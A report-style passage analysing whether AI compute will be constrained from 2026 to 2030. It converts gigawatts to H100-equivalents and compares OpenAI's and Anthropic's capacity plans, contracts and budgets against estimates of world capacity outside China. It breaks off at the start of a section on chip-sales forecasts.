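# Whether AI compute is constrained from 2026 to 2030, and how much capacity OpenAI and Anthropic leave for others outside China

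## What a gigawatt of AI compute is and what it means for compute to be constrained

AI compute is the capacity of specialized chips to do the arithmetic that AI models need. Developers use it for training new models, for research experiments and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Nvidia, whose chips are called GPUs, supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

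OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "compute is the scarcest resource in AI." Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. To judge whether compute is constrained through 2030, and how much of it OpenAI and Anthropic will leave for everyone else, we need quantities that companies report in several incompatible ways.

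### IT power and facility power

Companies usually give the size of an AI data center as the electricity it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Power is a convenient measure because a site has to secure it before anything can run, and because outsiders can estimate it from permits and satellite pictures of cooling equipment even when the owner keeps its chip orders secret. It is also easy to convert into cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database gives a figure of about $38 billion to build and fill a gigawatt of computing equipment, whatever the generation of chip, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time.

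The figure is a ceiling, like the rating on a fuse. Actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity, because machines idle and need maintenance.

How much compute a gigawatt represents depends on which equipment the figure covers. One Nvidia GPU in the Blackwell-generation GB200 model draws about 1,200 watts by itself. Adding its share of the server's ordinary processors and other parts brings the total to 1,833 watts, and adding its share of the network switches and management machines that connect the servers brings it to 2,090. This total is its IT power, the peak draw of all the computing equipment. Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.4 to cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which gives about 2,900 watts of facility power, the draw of the whole building.

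The ratio between the last two numbers is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × PUE

At a PUE of 1.3, 1 GW of facility power supports about 0.77 GW of IT power. 1.3 is a reasonable default for a mixed group of sites because the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks need 19.6 GW of facility power for 15.1 GW of IT power. For a single site, Epoch AI uses 1.2 if the owner is a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud owners, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) and 1.4 otherwise.

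Published PUE figures tend to be lower than these, but capacity calculations need the peak ratio, because a site's power supply has to cover the hottest afternoon, when cooling needs the most power. Google's 2025 average of 1.09 across its data centers, for example, is based on energy used over the whole year.

Gigawatts below are IT power unless labeled otherwise. Companies often leave the label off.

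### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

One data center can have several times the computing capacity of another with the same power. The usual unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip (a 2022 model), which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. The capacity of a group of chips in H100-equivalents is their combined peak 8-bit performance divided by that figure.

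OpenAI is the best example to work through because it has published its power capacity, which was about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's rented fleet has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew, which works out to about three Hoppers (the H100 and its close relatives) for every two Blackwells. An installed Hopper uses 1,453 watts of IT power and counts as 1 H100-equivalent, while an installed Blackwell uses 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. At those rates, 1.9 GW can power roughly 660,000 Hoppers and 450,000 Blackwells, or just under 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

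Epoch AI's full model also includes some older chips and allows for rounding and error in OpenAI's figure. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median works out to about 0.9 million per gigawatt. The model includes a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, which would cut the total to just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million, which suggests that OpenAI meant IT power.

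The ratio of 0.9 million belongs to that fleet at that date. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the ratio climbs as companies install them:

| Hardware | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.75 million |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.92 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.21 million |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | about 3.5 million |

The last row uses NVIDIA's published specifications for Rubin, its newest system and the successor to Blackwell. A 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which together perform 7 × 10²⁰ dense 8-bit operations per second. NVIDIA does not state whether the 100 MW is IT or facility power. If it is facility power at a PUE of 1.3, a gigawatt of IT power supports nearer 4.6 million H100 equivalents. Either way, a gigawatt of Rubin has at least five times the rated computing power of a gigawatt of H100s, so a developer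 that adds most of its capacity in 2027 will get far more computing power per gigawatt than one that did so in 2024. A lab whose chips are newer than average can therefore have a much smaller share of the world's gigawatts than of its computing power.

The 3.5 million figure depends on the number format used to compare chips. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic but only about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The figure also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a model writes its answers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents work well for comparing fleets of similar age but are rough across chip generations. Gigawatts are also a rough measure, but more obviously so.

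### What counts as capacity

A capacity figure can describe the total stock or the amount added in a year, and the two grow at different rates. If the world has 10 GW and adds 20 GW in a year, the stock triples. If it adds another 20 GW the next year, the stock grows by only two-thirds, to 50 GW, even though annual additions have not slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. A projection to 2030 has to apply a growth rate to the quantity it describes, then add each year's new capacity to the stock and subtract the chips that owners retire.

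To relate a lab's spending to its capacity, this report uses the gigawatt-year, which is one gigawatt held for one year. A lab that grows steadily from 1 GW in January to 3 GW in December ends the year with 3 GW but has paid for an average of 2 GW, or two gigawatt-years.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The market is growing so fast that a delay of a few months means a fifth or more of all the compute sold is not yet running.

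Counts of compute owned and compute used can overlap. Google, for example, rents some of its TPUs to Anthropic, so an analyst who subtracts both Google's holdings and Anthropic's use from the world total removes those TPUs twice. The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's use are also not quite comparable. OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which Epoch AI estimates at up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic's total includes the equivalent machines at its cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for them.

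Most confusion in news coverage comes from mixing operating capacity with contracted or announced capacity. Operating capacity is running now, contracted capacity has a signed commitment behind it, and announced capacity is a stated plan. OpenAI had 1.9 GW operating at the end of 2025. The following April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of infrastructure in the United States. That same month, Stargate, its main construction program, had 0.3 GW operating at its US sites, all in Abilene, Texas, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page. OpenAI planned for 30 GW by 2030, according to a memo obtained by Bloomberg and described by Futurism.

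A single company's capacity could therefore be accurately reported as any of four figures, from 0.3 to 30 GW. OpenAI does not define "secured", though it most naturally means contracted, and does not say what type of power the 10 GW measures. If it is facility power at a PUE of 1.3, it equals 7.7 GW of IT power. Adding the 10 GW to the 1.9 GW without checking for sites included in both figures could also count some capacity twice.

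Creative Strategies' *Counting Real AI Capacity* uses a stricter definition. It counts a megawatt only once that megawatt has power and equipment, has passed commissioning and can earn revenue. The firm tracks fourteen steps between ordering a GPU and billing for it, and expects less capacity in 2027 and 2028 than the public pipeline implies.

### What "constrained" means

If GPUs were free, every developer would want more of them, and many want more even at today's prices. When a company wants more compute than it has, that mainly shows that compute is worth more to the company than it costs. Friar wrote that more compute in 2023–2025 would have brought OpenAI customers faster. That is very likely true, but it would be equally true in a market where anyone could rent a thousand GPUs the same day.

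Economists use "shortage" more narrowly, for a market in which buyers want more at the going price than sellers have. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this sense when it compares demand at current prices with supply. Epoch AI expects a crunch to make access to the best models more expensive and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. Prices and waiting lists can show that compute is tight, but not why or for how long.

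For a forecast to 2030, it is more useful to ask which input is the binding constraint, meaning that more of it would add capacity and more of the others would not. A small example has three inputs: chips, sites with power, and money. Its numbers are invented, except for the cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is a real estimate.

| Input | Enough for, in the next six months | Enough for, in the next four years |
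|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 GW | 120 GW |
| Powered sites | 6 GW | 100 GW |
| Money | 10 GW ($380 billion) | 80 GW ($3.04 trillion) |
| Capacity added | 6 GW | 80 GW |

A gigawatt of capacity needs chips, powered sites and money, so the smallest number in each column sets the total. Over six months, powered sites are the limit. Two more gigawatts' worth of chips would sit unused, and another $100 billion would only let some buyers outbid others for the same 6 GW. Over four years, money is the limit, because spending in the example continues at the same rate while chipmakers finish new factories and builders finish new sites. In the four-year case, an extra $100 billion adds 2.6 GW.

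The answer changes over time because chips and sites arrive long after they are ordered. OpenAI's data center in Abilene takes about two years to build, so at that pace a data center ordered today can't relieve a shortage of sites next spring. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says infrastructure "must be planned years before it is needed", while demand changes much faster. A claim that power or chips are the bottleneck therefore means little unless it gives a date.

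Adding more of the scarcest input raises capacity only until another input becomes the limit. In the six-month column, more sites help up to 8 GW, after which chips are the limit. When the second-lowest limit is only slightly above the lowest, it deserves nearly as much attention, because fixing the first shortage adds only the difference between the two.

The test applies to the world's total compute, and a single buyer's experience can differ. A startup with enough money can nearly always get GPUs by outbidding someone else, so its constraint is money, even in a month when no amount of money could increase the total. Capacity can also grow at a record pace while small developers find nothing to rent, because larger ones reserved it years earlier.

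Measuring compute in gigawatts can also hide some of the slack. If powered sites are the limit, an owner can replace H100s with Rubin chips and get about five times the theoretical computing power from the same power supply. Compute would therefore still grow despite a shortage of sites, provided the new chips were available to buy.

### The residual

How much the rest of the world gets is a subtraction:

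residual capacity = world AI capacity − China's part − use by OpenAI and Anthropic

The formula excludes China because US export controls have made it a partly separate market with its own chips. All the terms must share a unit, a date and a status. The best-known world figure, Epoch AI's estimate that the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, measures facility power rather than IT power and includes chips not yet installed. Dividing by 1.4 gives about 21 GW of IT power, and excluding the roughly one-fifth of chips awaiting installation leaves about 17 GW. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is 6% of the 30 GW figure and 11% of the 17 GW figure. Using 30 GW for the world and installed IT power for the other terms would nearly double the world total and overstate the residual by 13 GW.

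Subtraction also magnifies relative errors. If the world has 100 GW, give or take 20, and the terms subtracted from it total 60 GW, the residual is 40 GW, give or take 20, so the uncertainty rises from 20% to 50%.

This report singles out OpenAI and Anthropic because they get nearly all their compute from the market in which other developers also have to rent. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than either of them uses, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, including outside customers. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, may have used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives medians of 1.58 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with wide, overlapping ranges.

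OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the supply of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if compute that starts at 20% of the world's total grows a third faster than that total each year, its share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is an illustration and not a forecast, but no other developer's plans could change the capacity left for others outside China as much.

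Not all of the capacity left after subtracting OpenAI's and Anthropic's share will be for rent. Google and Meta will keep much of this residual for search, advertising and their own models, and other tenants will hold long contracts on more of it. For a developer looking for chips in 2029, the relevant figure is the uncommitted capacity, which is the part of the residual that no owner or tenant has reserved.

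## Estimating how much capacity OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have by 2030

OpenAI's capacity figures come mostly from a memo to its investors, and Anthropic's come from a competitor, reporters and a newsletter that tracks data center construction. Nearly every figure after 2025 is a plan or projection, and a company that is raising money has an incentive to present a big plan. Spending is a partly independent check. A lab pays for capacity as long as it holds it, so its compute budget through 2030 limits how many gigawatts it can have over that period.

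### OpenAI's path to 30 GW

OpenAI sent the memo in April 2026 under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, and that the company planned to reach 30 GW by 2030. It had identified more than 8 GW, and a person familiar with the plans told Kim that it had "line of sight" to another 14 GW. Together these make more than 22 GW, which leaves less than 8 GW of the target with no stated source. Capacity that is "identified" or in "line of sight" is not necessarily under contract.

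For the years in between, Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, a little slower than the threefold annual growth of the two years before. There is no published figure for 2026, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025 (worked out below), that would pay for about 5.7 GW by December.

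| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Status | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | Operating | OpenAI's memo |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | Operating | OpenAI's memo |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Operating | OpenAI's memo |
| 2026 | about 5.7 GW | Calculated | Brockman's $50 billion, at 2025 prices |
| 2027 | 10–12 GW | Planned | OpenAI's internal forecast, via Epoch AI |
| 2030 | 30 GW | Announced | OpenAI's memo |

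The 30 GW is probably IT power, like the 1.9 GW in the same memo. If it is facility power at a PUE of 1.3, the target is 23 GW of IT power.

Five months after the memo, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, still gave OpenAI's plan as 30 GW. But OpenAI now expected to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up 13% from $665 billion earlier in the year. The larger budget for the same capacity could mean that OpenAI expects higher prices or expects to reach 30 GW sooner.

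The largest single site in the plans is a proposed 10 GW campus in Ohio. The Chinese-language article *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦* (董, June 2026) described advanced talks for OpenAI to lease the campus, which would cost at least $500 billion to complete. Because the article reports talks and not a signed lease, the campus counts as announced capacity at most. A signed lease would turn up to 10 GW of the plan into contracted capacity, but it would presumably count toward the 30 GW, so adding the two figures would double-count it.

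### Anthropic's path to 15 GW

The usual starting point for Anthropic, 1.4 GW in 2025, comes from the same OpenAI memo. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was far ahead, so the figure needs checking. At 1.4 GW, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic would be 0.85 million per gigawatt, which is believable for a fleet that mixes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI also judged that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025."

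OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW at the end of 2027. These estimates are out of date because, since April, Anthropic has agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale and has ordered 2 GW of AMD chips.

*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports higher projections from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, of 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Measured AI's figure for 2025 is 1.4 GW, the same as in OpenAI's memo. It may have taken the number from that memo, so the match is only weak evidence that the number is right.

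| End of year | Anthropic's capacity | Status | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | Operating | OpenAI's estimate |
| 2026 | 3–4 GW, or 5 GW | Projected | OpenAI, or Measured AI |
| 2027 | 7–8 GW, or 9.5 GW | Projected | OpenAI, or Measured AI |
| 2028 | over 15 GW | Contracted, with projected timing | Measured AI |

The contracts behind the 15 GW are easier to trace. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, added up the deals that Anthropic had made since the previous October. It arrived at $517 billion and at least 14.8 GW, on top of the 1–2 GW that Anthropic already had. Anthropic did not publish this total. These are the main deals:

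| Partner | Capacity | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | 11 GW | over $300 billion | About ten years |
| AMD | 2 GW | not stated | A chip order |
| Microsoft | about 1 GW | at least $30 billion | Cloud rental |
| Lambda and Nscale | at least 0.46 GW | $80 billion | Six years of cloud rental |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | 0.4 GW | not stated | Twenty-year data center lease |
| SpaceX | not stated | up to $45 billion | Cloud rental to May 2029 |
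| Fluidstack | not stated | $50 billion | Data centers in Texas and New York |

The AMD order comes from 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, another Chinese-language summary of the tally, and the rest comes from Parekh. The five capacities in the table add up to 14.9 GW, 0.1 GW more than the published total. That total therefore appears to include AMD's chips as separate capacity and leave out SpaceX and Fluidstack.

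### Counting each gigawatt once

The chips, the building and the cloud service for a single gigawatt can each have their own contract, lenders and press release, so adding up the announced capacity can count the same gigawatt two or three times.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an Anthropic project where it would be easy to count the same capacity more than once. Anthropic is leasing more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs from a company that borrowed to buy them. Five data center projects are building 1.43 GW of IT capacity, which Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. The chips will go into these buildings, so the project amounts to 1.43 GW at most, and closer to 1 GW until Anthropic gets more chips. Adding the chip lease to the building leases would give more than 2.4 GW, and then adding the developers' announcements for each site would bring the total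 to almost 4 GW.

Parekh describes one of the five sites, in Louisiana, as a 330 MW campus that delivers 245 MW of usable compute. The larger number is facility power and the smaller one is IT power, a ratio of 1.35. A list of deals that takes some capacities from utilities and others from chip suppliers will mix the two measures. If all of Anthropic's 15 GW were facility power, it would be only 11.5 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3.

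OpenAI's deals overlap in the same way. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW, starting in the first half of 2027. The deal falls under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). TensorWave will house some of the AMD chips from that partnership, so the deal doesn't add to OpenAI's total.

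The safest method is to count by site, because a building's power supply can run only one full set of chips at a time. Chip orders and cloud contracts with no named site go on a separate list. The Information's tally is fairly accurate by this method. Some of AMD's 2 GW of chips could go into the Kentucky site, in which case 0.4 GW should be removed to avoid double counting. Leaving out the Fluidstack buildings was probably right, because they could hold TPUs from the Google deal. The tally also omits SpaceX's machines, which should be included and would add about 1 GW, estimated at the going price.

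Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) matched only 5.9–9.6 GW of the 15 GW to specific data centers. Some of the remaining 5–9 GW may go into cloud companies' existing buildings, and the companies have no reason to disclose those plans. If a large data center takes about two years to build, as OpenAI's did in Abilene, construction on the rest has to start by the end of 2026 for it to open by the end of 2028. So 15 GW looks ambitious for 2028, but reaching it by 2030 allows for two years of delays.

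### Separating firm contracts from options

An agreement may also let a lab use more capacity than it has to pay for. Anthropic's funding announcement, published by its investor GIC, describes the Amazon agreement as being for "up to five gigawatts of new capacity." This wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so anyone making a cautious estimate should look for the smallest amount that Anthropic must buy.

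Anthropic's IPO prospectus contains such minimums, in dollars. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft through June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Those two minimums total $231 billion, at least a fifth less than the "over $300 billion" in the press tally.

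Other contracts allow early exit. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. By June 2026, Anthropic had also signed letters of intent with data center developers for more than 1 GW. These were the weakest commitments, because they were non-binding and gave Anthropic time to inspect the sites.

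A contract with an exit clause is still some evidence of planned capacity. Anthropic was short of compute throughout 2026 and has little reason to give any up soon. The SpaceX deal has grown, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the agreements made between May and October at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. But the deal is weak evidence about capacity in 2030, because it can be cancelled and ends before then.

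### What a gigawatt-year costs

Comparing budgets with capacity requires a price per gigawatt-year. OpenAI's 2025 figures supply one. If capacity grows at a steady percentage rate from A to B, its average over the period is

average = (B − A) / ln(B / A)

where ln is the natural logarithm. OpenAI went from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, so it held 1.13 GW on average. Its cloud bill of $16.3 billion then works out to about $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year. If capacity grew by the same number of megawatts each month instead, the average would be 1.25 GW and the price $13 billion.

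Recent contracts fall on both sides of this price:

| What the tenant gets | Price per gigawatt-year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin systems from Nscale and Lambda | $16 billion | 22V Research's estimate from recent deals |
| OpenAI's whole fleet in 2025 | $14.5 billion | $16.3 billion for 1.13 GW |
| Chips at Anthropic's Louisiana site | $9.8 billion | About $200 million a month for 245 MW |
| A building with power but no chips | $2 billion | 22V Research |

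The first and last rows come from 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. The Louisiana price comes from an analyst's estimate, quoted by Parekh, of what Anthropic might pay a cloud provider at disclosed long-term rates. Anthropic's TPU lease supports a similar price. Repaying $34.5 billion of debt over five years takes $6.9 billion a year for slightly more than 1 GW of chips. Adding $2 billion a year for the building brings the annual cost to about $9 billion before interest and electricity.

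A price list like this also helps catch mistakes. The Lambda and Nscale contracts are worth $80 billion over six years. If they covered only 0.46 GW, they would cost $29 billion per gigawatt-year, nearly twice what 22V Research estimates for the same two companies. At $16 billion per gigawatt-year, the same money would buy 0.83 GW. The 0.46 GW figure is a minimum and probably covers only part of the contracted capacity.

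By contrast, the reported $300 billion for the Amazon and Google deals is too little to pay for 11 GW over ten years. That would be 110 gigawatt-years, which would cost about $1.1 trillion even at the Louisiana price. At that price, $300 billion buys 31 gigawatt-years, or less than three years of the full 11 GW. Much of the capacity must therefore arrive late in the contracts, be optional, or require further payments not included in the total.

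### OpenAI's plan against its budget

If OpenAI's capacity grows smoothly from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it will grow 74% a year. It would average 10.2 GW over the five years, so OpenAI would use 51 gigawatt-years. At $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year, that would cost about $740 billion, close to the $750 billion that OpenAI expects to spend.

The match is less reassuring than it looks. On the smooth path, OpenAI would have only 5.7 GW at the end of 2027, about half of its own forecast. A path that passes through 12 GW that year uses many more gigawatt-years:

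| | Smooth growth | Growth through 12 GW in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3.3 GW | 4.8 GW |
| End of 2027 | 5.7 GW | 12 GW |
| End of 2028 | 9.9 GW | 16.3 GW |
| End of 2029 | 17.3 GW | 22.1 GW |
| End of 2030 | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| Gigawatt-years used | 51 | 70 |
| Cost at $14.5 billion each | $740 billion | $1,010 billion |
| Price at which $750 billion is enough | $14.7 billion | $10.7 billion |

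OpenAI's three numbers (low double-digit gigawatts in 2027, 30 GW in 2030 and $750 billion) are consistent only if it pays an average of about $11 billion per gigawatt-year. That price is possible. Building and equipping a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years, which would leave an owner about $3 billion a year for electricity, interest and profit. Anthropic seems to get prices in this range for TPUs. But OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia systems, and the newest of those rent for around $16 billion per gigawatt-year.

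If the price stays at $14.5 billion and OpenAI reaches 12 GW in 2027, the rest of the $750 billion supports only about 15 GW by the end of 2030. OpenAI would then need a larger budget to reach 30 GW, and it has already raised its forecast once this year. Its 2026 spending of $50 billion is more than either column needs for the first year, which also suggests that it is following the faster path. Thirty gigawatts is best treated as a plan that OpenAI could achieve with cheaper capacity or more money. A reasonable lower figure is 22 GW, the amount it had at least located by April 2026.

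### Which total to use for Anthropic

We have a payment schedule for Anthropic, but we first have to choose between several totals that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | December 2025 | Server rental that Anthropic planned through 2029 |
| $517 billion | September 6, 2026 | Deals announced over eleven months, at up to their full value |
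| $542–567 billion | October 26, 2026 | $417 billion of commitments in the first public prospectus, plus $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity |
| $895.4 billion | November 2, 2026 | Compute and infrastructure commitments in the amended prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | November 10, 2026 | Purchase and lease obligations in the next amendment |

Part of the increase is real. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) lists, as of June 30, $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Later agreements added about $245 billion. The sum of $832 billion is too high because the three amounts partly overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion, while Forlini got at most $567 billion from the same document.

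Forlini also dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025. If Global Data Center Hub's figures are correct, that date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled only about $105 billion at the end of 2025.

The rest of the difference comes from what each total includes. The press tally covers announced deals and can include spending that Anthropic may never make. The November totals cover obligations, announced or not, including 20-year contracts for power and buildings. Anthropic leaves the estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations, so that amount would be on top of the November totals.

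EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion is the right figure for a forecast to 2030, because the totals above all include later years or leave out recent deals.

### Anthropic's commitments against its path

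Anthropic's commitments of $451.6 billion for October 2026 to December 2030 would buy 31 gigawatt-years at OpenAI's 2025 price of $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year. On Measured AI's path, Anthropic would use about 1 gigawatt-year in the last quarter of 2026, 7 in 2027 and 12 in 2028. If it then stayed at 15 GW, it would use 15 gigawatt-years in each of 2029 and 2030, bringing the total to 50. The commitments would cover about three-fifths of that total.

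A lower price could explain most of the gap. At the Louisiana price of $9.8 billion per gigawatt-year, the same money would buy 46 gigawatt-years. 22V Research expects custom chips such as TPUs to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, which would bring the average price Anthropic pays closer to the Louisiana price.

However, Anthropic's current bills are higher. It spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $39 billion. If it was on track to have 5 GW in December, it held about 3.1 GW during that quarter and paid about $12.7 billion per gigawatt-year. If it instead paid the same price per gigawatt as OpenAI, it held 2.7 GW and will end the year with about 4 GW, the top of OpenAI's estimate.

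Short-term rentals are another possible reason. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the third-quarter bill, or $5 billion, went to such rentals. SpaceX's monthly fee could account for $3.75 billion of that. Anthropic can keep adding capacity this way without it appearing in a list of long-term commitments. If Anthropic spent $20 billion a year on short-term rentals until 2030, they would add about 6 gigawatt-years at OpenAI's price.

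The obligations table leaves out some TPU capacity. If Anthropic spread its spending on that capacity evenly from 2028 to 2031, it would spend $94–113 billion by the end of 2030, enough for another 6–8 gigawatt-years at OpenAI's price. With the short-term rentals, the total comes to about 44 of the 50 gigawatt-years that the path needs, even if the price doesn't fall.

Finally, Anthropic may have leased data centers without yet ordering the chips for them. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's prospectus as describing a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." Leasing a gigawatt of data center space without chips adds about $2 billion a year to the commitments, and the chips later add several times as much. The timing of the payments fits this explanation. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first twelve months, or $12 billion per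 gigawatt-year on Measured AI's path, which is close to what it pays now. For the remaining years, the figure drops to $8.6 billion per gigawatt-year. If low prices were the whole explanation, the first-year figure should be low too.

It's hard to say how much each reason contributes, and they overlap, since the deferred chips are probably in large part the extra TPUs. But the commitments pay for most of the 15 GW at long-term prices, and Anthropic has already described further purchases that could cover the rest, so reaching 15 GW doesn't require an unexplained source of money.

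### Two cases for Anthropic in 2030

The low case is about 15 GW. It assumes that Anthropic receives the capacity it had contracted by late 2026 and adds nothing more by 2030. Capacity could fall below this mainly if Anthropic doesn't use all of its options, or if suppliers deliver years late.

The high case for Anthropic is about 30 GW by 2030, equal to OpenAI's target. Better Data Center Project cites analysts who expect Anthropic to secure that much. Anthropic would have to grow by 41% a year to get there from 15 GW at the end of 2028, which is slower than its growth in any earlier year on Measured AI's path. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) gives a reason to expect continued growth: the two labs can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each unit of compute.

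In the high case, Anthropic would use 63 gigawatt-years of capacity from October 2026 onward. This would cost about $620 billion at the Louisiana price and $920 billion at OpenAI's price, which is $170–470 billion more than Anthropic has committed so far. The TPU purchases not included in Anthropic's table would cover more than half of the $170 billion.

Contracts signed by 2026 are bound to understate capacity in 2030. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so most of its purchases for 2030 would come in 2028 and 2029. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has underestimated its compute needs before. Within eleven months of telling investors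 that it would spend $180 billion through 2029, the company had commitments through 2030 of two and a half times that amount.

For these reasons, Anthropic's capacity is more likely to be above 15 GW than below it, and a single estimate might be 20–25 GW. If OpenAI reaches 30 GW, the two labs together would have 45 GW in the low case and 60 GW in the high case. If OpenAI gets only the 22 GW it had located by April 2026, the low total would fall to 37 GW.

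## Estimating the world's AI capacity in 2030 and subtracting China's

Published forecasts of the world's AI capacity in 2030 range from 109 GW to 435 GW. Forecasters disagree about how fast chipmakers can grow. They also use different dates and definitions of power, and rarely state either.

Estimates of AI capacity can differ threefold just because they define it differently. The AI chips sold through 2025 would draw over 10 GW by themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They need 21 GW of IT power, or about 30 GW of facility power, which is the figure most forecasters start from.

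A forecaster can extend the trend in chip sales, add up the data centers that companies have announced, or model how much computing customers will want.

### Extending chip sales

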